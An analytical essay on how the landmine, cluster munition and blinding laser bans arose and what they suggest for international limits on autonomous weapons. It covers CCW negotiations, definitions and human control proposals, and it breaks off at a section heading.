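# Landmine and cluster munition bans as precedents for limiting autonomous weapons

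## How mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers came to be banned

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States disagree on how to distinguish such weapons from, say, a missile that homes in on a ship by itself. Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) has campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, and much of its case rests on precedent. Governments gave up antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions they already had, and blinding lasers before armies regularly used them. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* credits civil society with driving all three bans. That is about right for mines and cluster munitions, but the laser ban began with two governments and owed a great deal to medical and technical experts.

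The bans build on two older rules of the law of war. One forbids indiscriminate weapons, which an army cannot direct at soldiers while sparing civilians. The other forbids unnecessary suffering, meaning injury to soldiers beyond what it takes to put them out of the fight. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study from the Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) give the example of a bullet that leaves glass shards in the body. Surgeons cannot find the glass on an X-ray, and the bullet stops the soldier without it. Rosert and Sauer (2020) point out in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the case against mines and cluster munitions drew on the first rule and the case against blinding lasers on the second.

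General rules leave room for argument about any particular weapon, so states usually need a specific treaty rule to settle whether a new weapon is legal. Sweden made this point in a 1994 working paper on lasers, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*. States usually negotiate such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework with a separate protocol for each weapon type. The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. States considered all three weapons there but agreed to ban only blinding lasers.

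### What the weapons do

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on it, touches it or comes close, and it stays live after the war ends. The CCW's original mine protocol tried to limit the harm by requiring armies to keep mines away from towns, or to mark and fence the minefields. Many ignored the rules, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s, according to Scharre and Lamberth, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries, and they had killed thousands of civilians and injured tens of thousands. Mines also kept farmers off their land and left poor families and hospitals to support amputees for life.

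A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that releases many small explosive submunitions over an area. *Explosive Remnants of War* (Maslen 2000), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the two types that NATO mainly used in its 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. An aircraft drops a canister that opens in mid-air and ejects 202 bomblets in the American version and 147 in the British one. Each bomblet can pierce armour, and its casing breaks into fragments that kill people tens of metres away, so the weapon is useful against a column of tanks and trucks. But bomblets that do not explode behave much like mines. They can fail when soft ground, undergrowth or wet weather cushions the impact that should set off the fuse, or when their parachutes catch in trees.

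The dud rate, the share of submunitions that fail to explode on landing and stay dangerous, therefore decides how much harm a campaign leaves behind. Small percentages matter because the numbers of submunitions are so large. Scharre and Lamberth report that American and British aircraft released about 380,000 submunitions in the Kosovo campaign. At the 5 percent dud rate in the bombs' specifications, that leaves

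380,000 × 0.05 = 19,000 duds.

Many common types do worse in practice, and at 15 percent the figure is

380,000 × 0.15 = 57,000 duds.

Other estimates start from fewer bombs. Human Rights Watch (1999) worked from about 1,600, which gives some 296,000 submunitions and nearly 15,000 duds at a 5 percent failure rate. NATO counted 289,536 submunitions in strikes inside Kosovo only, and expected a tenth of them to fail. A bomb disposal specialist with the peacekeeping force told Maslen that the failure rate ranged from 3 to 26 percent per canister and averaged between 10 and 15 percent. If that is right, the specified 5 percent rate is too low, and so is every estimate based on it.

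In the first year after the short war in Kosovo, antipersonnel mines killed or injured 176 people and dud cluster bomblets 151, according to UN records that Maslen reproduces. The bomblets were deadlier, killing 50 of their victims while the mines killed 22. In ICRC data, people hurt by bomblets were about five times as likely to be under 14 as people hurt by mines. After the 1991 Gulf War, duds killed about 1,220 Kuwaiti and 400 Iraqi civilians, according to Human Rights Watch.

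Blinding lasers had not harmed a comparable number of people. They are laser weapons designed specifically to cause permanent blindness. The beam destroys parts of the retina, usually including the area responsible for central vision, and no surgery or prosthesis can restore them. The expected victims were mostly soldiers, and a laser hits only what its user points it at, so campaigners could not easily argue that the weapons were indiscriminate. They had to argue that blinding an enemy soldier for life did more harm than combat required.

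### Lasers: persuasion inside the CCW

At the Red Cross movement's international conference of 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who worked on the ban, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states with an interest in the weapons opposed the resolution, while most of the others considered the issue science fiction. Sweden then raised the issue twice at the UN General Assembly and met the same indifference.

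The ICRC responded by convening four meetings of experts on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991 to collect evidence. At the first, experts considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and whether they would in fact blind. At the second, specialists studied the technical and medical questions. Opponents of a ban had been arguing that a soldier is better off blind than dead, so participants at the third meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries and examined its psychological effects. At the fourth, they discussed the law. Participants disagreed over whether existing rules already prohibited the weapons, but the great majority wanted a specific treaty rule and thought a new CCW protocol was the sensible way to get one.

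The outcry over mines created an opportunity to ban blinding lasers. It led France to ask in 1993 for a conference to review the CCW, and Sweden pressed until the conference's mandate also allowed for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 states had spoken in favour of a laser ban. The United States was the only state to oppose any protocol on lasers, but under the consensus rule a single state could block one.

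Lobbying and bad publicity for the weapons changed the American position. The ICRC had issued a short brochure with a cover photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and it recruited medical associations and blinded veterans' groups. In the spring of 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising injury to enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the cause, because officials could no longer treat the weapon as a distant prospect. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, which prompted a high-level Pentagon review, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the review conference opened in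 Vienna, the Pentagon renounced lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and endorsed negotiations.

That phrase became the core of the protocol, which the conference adopted on 13 October 1995. The ICRC had wanted a wider ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who used laser range-finders might then face war crimes charges for accidents, and the protocol did not ban such lasers. Ten states also wanted to prohibit production, but the proposal failed after four states replied that it would require verification measures, for which the conference had no time. Austria secured a ban on transfers. China, which had given no sign of its view before the conference, also agreed to the protocol. Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first prohibition of a weapon before its battlefield use since 1868. Rosert and Sauer note that armies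 had already used some laser variants in the field, so the ban was pre-emptive in the sense that it came before regular use.

### Mines: Canada's challenge

The Vienna conference dealt mainly with mines, and it failed on that issue. The campaign against mines had grown out of aid work. British deminers set up the Mines Advisory Group in 1989 to deal with mines in Afghanistan and Cambodia. Two years later, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German charity Medico International agreed to launch a joint campaign, which the American activist Jody Williams then organised. In October 1992, these three groups joined with Handicap International, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights to found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, point out that the ICRC was not among the founders. Its leaders preferred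 mines that destroy themselves after a time, and it did not endorse a ban until February 1994.

Only 14 states supported a ban at Vienna. Delegates adjourned without agreement, and in May 1996 they settled on an amended protocol that still permitted antipersonnel mines, with stricter rules for "dumb" mines than for "smart" ones that switch themselves off. On the sidelines, the campaigners had been meeting with the 14 states to plan their next steps.

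Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Fifty came as full participants and 24 as observers, according to a participant's account published by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights. As planned, the meeting agreed on a declaration and a list of practical steps. The declaration called for a binding ban at the earliest possible date. In the closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called on governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, which few in the room had expected. The president of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General backed the idea at once, according to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*.

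The next fourteen months are now known as the Ottawa Process. Human Rights Watch (2011) recalls a rush of conferences, some to draft the treaty and many more to build political support for it, region by region. Formal negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. The United States announced in August that it would take part, tried to change the text, and pulled out about a month later. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, reported that this changed nothing of substance in the final draft. On 3 December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Williams and the campaign had won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn.

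### Cluster munitions: the same move again

The mine campaigners at first disagreed about whether to seek a ban on cluster munitions. Handicap International suggested one as early as 1998, but Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group resisted. In a memorandum to CCW delegates in December 1999, Human Rights Watch asked for a moratorium until governments could show that technical fixes or new restrictions worked, and for a dud rate below 1 percent.

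A treaty that set a maximum failure rate for submunitions would depend on measuring that rate. An analysis of the M85 submunition, made available by the British disarmament group Article 36 (2008), concluded that acceptance tests may reveal little or nothing about the danger to civilians after a war. States would have no accurate way to assess compliance with such a treaty.

In 2003 the mine campaign's steering committee, with one addition, became the core of a new Cluster Munition Coalition. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, a few people who had worked on mines persuaded the rest of the coalition over the next two years to demand a complete ban, as the mine campaign had. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 gave campaigners a recent example to cite. That November the CCW's next review conference ended without agreement to negotiate a treaty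 on the weapons.

Norway then followed Canada's example of ten years earlier and announced that it would host talks for any government willing to work towards a ban. The Oslo Process began in Oslo in February 2007, when 46 states pledged to conclude a ban by the end of 2008. Further rounds followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. In December, 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, but its definition of them exempts some weapons that release a few self-destructing submunitions.

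### What leaving the CCW changed

Canada and Norway changed who could take part in the decision and how many had to agree. In the Ottawa Process, as Rosert and Sauer describe it, only states that explicitly supported the goal of a ban had full voting rights. Everyone else, including NGOs, could observe and speak. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. The Oslo Process also brought together willing participants and allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

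The Vienna and Oslo negotiations show fairly clearly how American influence depended on whether American consent was required. At Vienna in 1995, a laser protocol needed American consent, and the United States gave it in return for its own wording. At Oslo in 1997, the United States wanted changes to the mine treaty, did not get them and left, and the treaty went ahead. A process open only to willing states can produce a strong text quickly, but it cannot bind the states that stay away, and China, India and Russia never joined the mine talks.

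The campaigns differed as much as the forums did. On lasers, the ICRC worked mainly through expert reports and private talks with officials, and it did not shame governments in public. The mine campaign shamed them by publishing lists of states that obstructed or supported a ban. It also showed delegates photographs of amputees and brought survivors into the negotiations. Princess Diana's visits to minefields brought the issue to people who had never heard of the CCW. According to Rosert and Sauer, the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims of mines despite data to the contrary. The cluster munition campaign used most of the same methods, with unexploded bomblets in place of mines. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that the real achievement of both campaigns was to take questions about the use of force away from commanders and arms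 control diplomats and put them before the public.

Public pressure of this kind needs victims. Experts can persuade delegates without them, but the campaigners against blinding lasers had other advantages. Everyone can imagine going blind, and by 1995 the campaigners could show delegates a sales leaflet for such a weapon.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The first organised opposition to autonomous weapons came from academics. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, called for international rules in 2007 and two years later co-founded a committee of scholars to promote them. The large disarmament organisations thought the subject too close to science fiction, as most governments had said of lasers in 1986. That changed in 2012. In March, Article 36, which two leaders of the cluster munition campaign had founded the year before, publicly called for a ban. In November,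 seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to form a coalition, though *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) counts ten founders. Days after the meeting, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing for a pre-emptive ban.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013. An article in the journal Ethik und Militär describes it as modelled on the campaigns against mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had helped Jody Williams run the mine campaign, and Williams coined the name "killer robots". Seven of the eight organisations on the first steering committee had been closely involved in the mine campaign or had leaders who had been.

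Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find the new campaign's resemblance to the earlier ones suspicious. Autonomous weapons had no victims to photograph and no government sponsor like Canada or Norway, and Sharkey's committee had asked for regulation. In their view, the new coalition demanded a ban on humanitarian grounds because that was what its members knew how to campaign for. Their evidence on personnel and timing is strong, but it does less to show that the demand was wrong, since experienced campaigners may also choose a method because it has worked twice. Human Rights Watch bases its case for acting before there are victims on the laser ban. Within six months of the coalition's launch, states agreed to begin talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW.

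## What makes a ban clear, and whether autonomous weapons allow it

Popes condemned the crossbow in 1097 and again in 1139, yet it was widely used by the end of the twelfth century. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, has held so far. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that a ban's chances depend on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it is in war and how many actors must cooperate. Scharre and Lamberth later restated and extended the argument under two headings, desirability and feasibility.

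Desirability means whether states want a ban at all. A state would like its enemies to give up a dangerous weapon but would rather keep its own, so it weighs the weapon's military value against its horror. Horror includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, the risk of setting off a war in a crisis, and threats to the social order. Knights probably hated the crossbow because a commoner with little training could kill a nobleman with it. Military value counts for most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but they give their owners a decisive advantage, and the nuclear powers have kept them. Most states have given up gas, although it has some military value because the threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks.

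A ban is feasible if it can work once states want one. States need a clear line between what they may and may not do, and they must be able to follow it in practice. In the 1930s, states agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships before getting the crews to safety. But a submarine that surfaces to do this loses its concealment, and compliance collapsed in the Second World War. States must also be able to see whether others comply. A ban is easier to sustain if it needs the cooperation of only a few states.

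This framework is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Scharre and Lamberth concede that they see no clear reason for states to find a blinding laser worse than a weapon that kills, or death by poison worse than other deaths in war. If a weapon's horror depends on how states have come to feel about it, an observer can hardly measure it before they act. Clarity is easier to judge in advance, because anyone can read a draft treaty and ask what it would forbid.

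Scharre and Lamberth built on earlier lists by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts considers what makes a weapon open to regulation of any kind, and his six factors all concern the weapon and its reputation: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it upsets the existing order, and notoriety. Crootof considers only bans. Her eight factors include military usefulness and unnecessary suffering, but also features of the treaty, such as whether it is narrow and clear, whether it builds on an earlier rule, and which states join. Both scholars give the most weight to effectiveness, but only Crootof lists clarity.

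### Focal points and total bans

Scharre takes his idea of clarity from the economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies at war can rarely negotiate, so each has to guess which limits the other will respect. They are most likely to settle on a limit that stands out and is simple enough for each to expect the other to observe it. Schelling called such a limit a focal point, and his example was "no gas". Once an army has used some gas, there is no obvious limit on how much it may use, where, or against whom.

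On this reasoning, a total ban should last longer than a rule that permits a weapon in some circumstances, and Scharre and Lamberth find that pattern in their historical cases. States have largely kept to complete bans on exploding bullets, biological weapons and blinding lasers. By contrast, they agreed in 1907 only not to bomb undefended cities from the air, and they broke that agreement in the Second World War. A ban that covers stockpiles also helps because an army that owns none of a weapon cannot use it in an emergency.

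Antipersonnel mines offer something close to a controlled comparison between conditional limits and a full ban. The CCW's 1980 protocol allowed the mines under certain conditions, so a minefield's legality could depend on its distance from a village or the state of a fence. Scharre and Lamberth rate the protocol unsuccessful and the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the mines outright, generally successful. They report that states have disposed of more than 53 million mines since signing the treaty.

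The Ottawa Treaty and the 1980 protocol differ in more than the simplicity of their rules. States that joined the treaty had mostly decided that they could do without mines, while the protocol had to suit states that meant to go on laying them. More generally, governments tend to accept total bans on weapons that they do not much need, and to insist on rules of use for weapons that they will not give up, such as aircraft and submarines. Some of the success that Scharre and Lamberth attribute to simplicity may therefore be due to the weapons' low military value. They also note that complicated rules can work. The American and Soviet missile treaties were very detailed and held for years, but only two states had to keep them, and in peacetime.

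### The fine print of the three bans

Members of the Ottawa Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines, and members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions promise the same about cluster munitions. Both treaties put their exceptions in the definitions. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters did this deliberately, because an absolute prohibition helps to stigmatise a weapon.

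Under the Ottawa Treaty, an antipersonnel mine is one designed to explode at "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine meant for vehicles remains legal, even with an anti-handling device that sets it off when someone tries to lift or disarm it. Such a mine can kill a person, but the treaty classifies it by its intended target.

The cluster treaty has a longer list of exceptions. It covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but not those that dispense flares or smoke, those designed only for air defence, or those that produce electronic effects. It also exempts a munition that meets five conditions together:

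- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Australia made sure the treaty let it keep its SMArt 155 artillery shells, which release two anti-tank submunitions. The conditions for this exemption are complicated but fairly easy to check. An inspector can count the submunitions, weigh one and look for the self-destruct mechanism. None sets a maximum dud rate, which would have been much harder to measure.

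The laser protocol bans weapons according to what they are designed to do, and sets no limit on power or wavelength. Range-finders therefore remain legal, as do "dazzlers" that blind only temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think that a rule about purpose suits a weapon that armies have not yet fielded, because negotiators cannot foresee the technical details. In 1899, for example, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. But purpose can be hard to prove. In 1995 Norinco's leaflet left little doubt about the purpose of its laser, but a more discreet manufacturer could have called a similar device a dazzler.

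Drafters could write detailed exceptions into the mine and cluster munition bans because they knew the weapons they were exempting. Such exceptions are harder to write for autonomous weapons, because some have been in service for decades and others do not exist yet.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the debate uses a definition that Rosert and Sauer trace to a 2012 US Defense Department directive, whose approach the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC later adopted. The definition is based on whether a human intervenes in selecting and engaging a target. The directive, as revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only a target,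 or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE), which has met since 2017, uses the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if an operator only sets the target's parameters. For example, if a soldier tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain type, the weapon still selects the tank. The American directive is more lenient where the operator has chosen a specific group of tanks. The draft also left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Both the draft and the directive define autonomous weapons by what they can do, so a gun with an automatic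 mode qualifies even while its crew keeps that mode switched off.

States still disagreed in October 2025 about what counts as an autonomous weapon, according to Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). They were still negotiating the wording in the last week of the talks, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new suggestions from the chair on the defining paragraph dated 31 August 2026. On 4 September the group adopted by consensus a final report that included an agreed characterisation of the weapons. At a meeting the following week to prepare the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, the chair said the characterisation should give states a common understanding of the subject and remain useful for years. Austria welcomed the report but complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of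 them fundamental.

Existing weapons show why autonomous weapons are hard to define. An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier armed it, without human intervention. Read literally, "select and engage" could cover mines, and the American directive excludes them by name. A state could argue that a pressure plate neither identifies nor selects anything, but that argument would exempt a weapon from the definition because it is crude.

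The anti-tank submunitions in a SMArt 155 shell descend by parachute, scan the ground with sensors and fire at a vehicle that matches their programming. The gunner chooses the area they search but not the particular vehicle they hit. Under the American directive, the shell would probably count as semi-autonomous if the gunner was aiming at a known group of tanks. Under the experts' December draft, it seems to count as autonomous. A broad ban on autonomous weapons could therefore outlaw a munition that the cluster treaty allows partly because it can find a target for itself.

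Ships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A sailor switches the system on and can stop it, but an attack may leave only seconds to respond, so the system detects, selects and fires at the missile by itself. Rosert and Sauer point out that such terminal defences have engaged targets for decades without artificial intelligence. Both definitions include them, although most campaigners do not have them in mind. A treaty would need either an exception for them or a prohibition narrower than its definition.

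The hardest case is a drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link. Suppose a pilot marks a truck on a screen, jamming cuts the link, and the drone steers itself into that truck. A human selected the target, much as with a homing missile. But if the drone loses sight of the truck and attacks another one nearby, the machine has selected the target. The airframe, camera and warhead may be identical in both cases, and a witness on the ground could not tell which had happened.

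### A ban or a duty of human control

Rosert and Sauer argue that this difficulty arises because autonomy is a function rather than a class of object. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, to varying degrees, and one system may perform some tasks autonomously and others under human direction. Mines and blinding lasers also come in many designs, but people can recognise and categorise them fairly easily.

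Rosert and Sauer make this argument in a comparison of the campaigns against mines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Drawing on research into how international norms arise, they examined how each campaign presented its issue, how it tried to influence governments and the public, and which forum it used. They chose the two earlier campaigns because participants in the current debate often cite them, and because both succeeded, one inside the CCW and one outside it.

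They found that the campaign against autonomous weapons had recruited allies and lobbied governments effectively, much as its predecessors did, but that its message suited the subject less well. Mines tear off limbs and lasers blind people, while autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury to build a case around. Campaigners also argued that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, an argument that better technology may weaken.

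Rosert and Sauer therefore recommend arguing that delegating a decision to kill to a machine violates human dignity because it reduces the victim to an object. They want the campaign to seek a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, rather than a ban on a class of weapons. They also advise the campaign to keep working within the CCW and press for majority voting there.

Because both earlier campaigns succeeded, the study cannot show that a badly fitting message leads to failure, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that they cannot rank the factors. But their point about functions does not depend on the comparison, and the drone example supports it. The appeal to dignity is narrower than their proposed rule, because it applies to machines that kill people but gives no reason to object to a gun that shoots down missiles.

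A human control requirement obliges people to keep a set degree of control over the use of force. Its great advantage is that states do not have to sort weapons into legal and illegal kinds. A ship's crew can meet the requirement by limiting when and where its gun fires, and a drone pilot can do so by choosing the target before the link fails. The rule would also apply to weapons not yet invented. The Stop Killer Robots campaign had begun to support the idea by 2019 and now asks for both prohibitions and positive obligations, covering a wide range of systems.

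The usual phrase is "meaningful human control", which the group Article 36 introduced into the debate. The obvious objection is that "meaningful" is vague, and Rosert and Sauer themselves call the concept "still quite fuzzy". A soldier who has two seconds to approve a target proposed by software has some control, but people will disagree about whether it is enough. By Scharre's reasoning, this is a serious fault, because a control requirement permits a weapon under certain conditions, as the 1980 mine protocol did, and "enough control" is no clearer a focal point than "some gas".

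The experts' December draft answers with a list of practical measures. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests that states limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can carry out on its own. A system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. A commander could write most of this into an order. But the draft contains no figures, and a limit that suits a warship at sea would be far too loose for a drone over a town.

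Governments have already interpreted the agreed language as requiring little of them. Russia told the September meeting that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. Türkiye, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, said that the final report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Neither state blocked the report. Its vague wording probably helped it pass, but would also make a breach harder to identify.

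### The Red Cross proposal

The Red Cross wants to combine a requirement for human control with firmer limits on targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the human control measures in the July draft of the report, and the draft's ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposes two additions. The first would bar states from developing or using LAWS that are designed or used to be triggered by people, or that have a target profile representing people. The second would let states use other autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

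The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. Even a machine that recognised soldiers might attack those who were wounded or surrendering. The restriction to objects that are military by nature addresses the problem that a target's status can change. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target by carrying troops may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon strikes it.

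This proposal resolves most of the hard cases. The ship's gun and the tank-hunting submunition would remain legal, subject to human control, but a drone that hunts soldiers by itself would be banned. "No autonomous weapons that target people" is about as close to a focal point as the subject allows, and Scharre has suggested a similar ban. The ICRC took the phrase "presence, proximity or contact" from the Ottawa Treaty, whose members already treat weapons triggered by people differently from those triggered by vehicles.

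It also carries over the compromises of that distinction. An autonomous weapon could still kill a tank's crew, just as an antivehicle mine can, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from dignity. If a weapon attacked soldiers in a pickup truck, it would be unclear whether it had targeted the people or the vehicle. And if the definition of LAWS covered simple mines, the clause would ban antipersonnel mines for states that have refused to join the Ottawa Treaty. Those states would presumably want an exception.

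The July draft contained neither addition. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, written about the 2025 talks, Article 36 had already judged that states were unlikely to agree soon to prohibit antipersonnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC nevertheless considered the July draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch took the same view of the final report in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and that the talks will continue until 2028.

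## Military utility and whether bans survive war

A government that expects to need a weapon has reason not to sign a treaty banning it, however clear the treaty is. Some sceptics go further and argue that states give up only the weapons they can spare. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree, observing that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but they think it is too simple to conclude that states will never ban a useful one.

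Scharre's main counterexample is poison gas. Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks in the Second World War, but none used gas on the battlefield against the others. Scharre attributes this to fear of retaliation, and he and Lamberth argue more generally that fear of reprisals, rather than other countries' disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. The exceptions fit this explanation. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and the Syrian government gassed rebel-held areas in the 2010s, and neither victim could retaliate with gas. So a ban on a useful weapon can last between enemies who could both use it, but the example of gas offers little reassurance where only one side has the weapon.

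Petrova also rejects the view that states ban only useless weapons, but she credits the campaigners. They judged armies' arguments and conduct by principles the armies already professed, such as sparing civilians. An officer who defended cluster munitions then had to explain why their benefits justified the duds they left behind. If she is right, a weapon's value depends partly on argument, and campaigners can lower it. It is hard to tell how much the two campaigns did so, because most of the governments they persuaded saw little risk of invasion at the time.

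A weapon's usefulness can lead the states it threatens to support a ban. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When the rule came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy were making progress in aviation and opposed renewing it. Britain, which had refused to ratify the original rule, now wanted to extend it because aircraft threatened its naval supremacy. Too few states ratified the renewal for it to restrain anyone.

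### The laser protocol as a precedent

In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch argued that states could ban autonomous weapons based on the harm they foresaw, as they had done with blinding lasers. Careful drafting had kept range-finders out of the laser ban, and Human Rights Watch thought it could also separate fully autonomous weapons from other military robots. The organization accepted that autonomy could change warfare far more than one type of laser could, and saw this as a reason to act sooner.

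Rebecca Crootof replied the same year that the laser protocol is a poor precedent. The ban was narrow, and armies kept their dazzlers, which can stop an enemy from aiming, so they lost little by giving up lasers that blind permanently. Autonomous weapons promise much larger advantages. Crootof also pointed out that some were already in service, which makes it too late for a fully pre-emptive ban.

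Crootof has the stronger argument about what states give up militarily when they accept a ban. The laser protocol shows that states can act before there are victims, but it has never been tested by an army that badly wanted the weapon. The 1868 ban on explosive bullets is a somewhat harder test, because the bullets were useful against ammunition wagons. Russia proposed the ban and 19 states signed, but it applied only to wars among the signatories, so Britain remained free to use the bullets in its colonies.

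States later extended that narrow rule. In 1899 they also prohibited expanding "dum-dum" bullets, partly because these bullets resembled explosive ones. Britain objected that it needed them in colonial wars, but gave way by 1907. An incomplete first rule on autonomous weapons might therefore be worth having, if later negotiators could extend it. States also adopted successors to the rules on bombing, but only after air forces had destroyed cities in the Second World War.

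### The record of the mine and cluster munition bans

The campaigns behind the two treaties want the bans to succeed, but their annual surveys also report violations by treaty members. The figures below come from Landmine Monitor (2025), its 2026 edition as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and Mines Action Canada's (2026) summary of the 2026 cluster munition survey.

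| | Ottawa Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | over 55 million mines (as of 2025) | 1.49 million munitions, containing 179 million submunitions |
| Recorded deaths and injuries in 2025 | 6,929, including those from other unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |
| Use by members | Ukraine; Thailand accuses Cambodia, which denies it | none confirmed |
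| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |

The destruction of stocks is the treaties' clearest achievement, although an army can make or buy more weapons. No member of the cluster treaty still has declared stocks to destroy, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), though six keep some cluster munitions for training and research. Compliance with the mine treaty is less complete, as Greece and Ukraine still hold mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively.

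Casualty counts are a poor measure of either treaty. Recorded casualties from mines and other ordnance rose by 10 percent in 2025 (MAG, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026), and those from cluster munitions more than tripled. But 946 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties came from attacks in Myanmar and Ukraine, and neither country belongs to the cluster treaty. Myanmar, which has not joined the mine treaty either, had the most mine casualties. In Syria, where the number rose by more than half, civilians were returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. Improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type, and many of their makers belong to armed groups that cannot sign a treaty. The bans have probably prevented many other injuries, but nobody can count those.

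Members' conduct in war is a better test of whether a ban survives. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions since its adoption in 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them members, used the weapons in the year to mid-2026. Cluster munitions were also used in Mali, which is a member, but investigators could not establish who used them.

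The cluster munition treaty's good record is partly due to selection, since states that expect to need these weapons tend not to join. Thailand belongs to the mine treaty but not the cluster munition treaty. During its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia, it used cluster munitions and accused Cambodia, also a member of the mine treaty, of laying mines. Thailand's conduct suggests that membership matters. Ukraine also belongs only to the mine treaty, but it has used both weapons against the Russian invasion, which suggests that the effect of membership has limits. No member of the cluster munition treaty has yet had to fight off an invasion on that scale.

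### American restraint and its end

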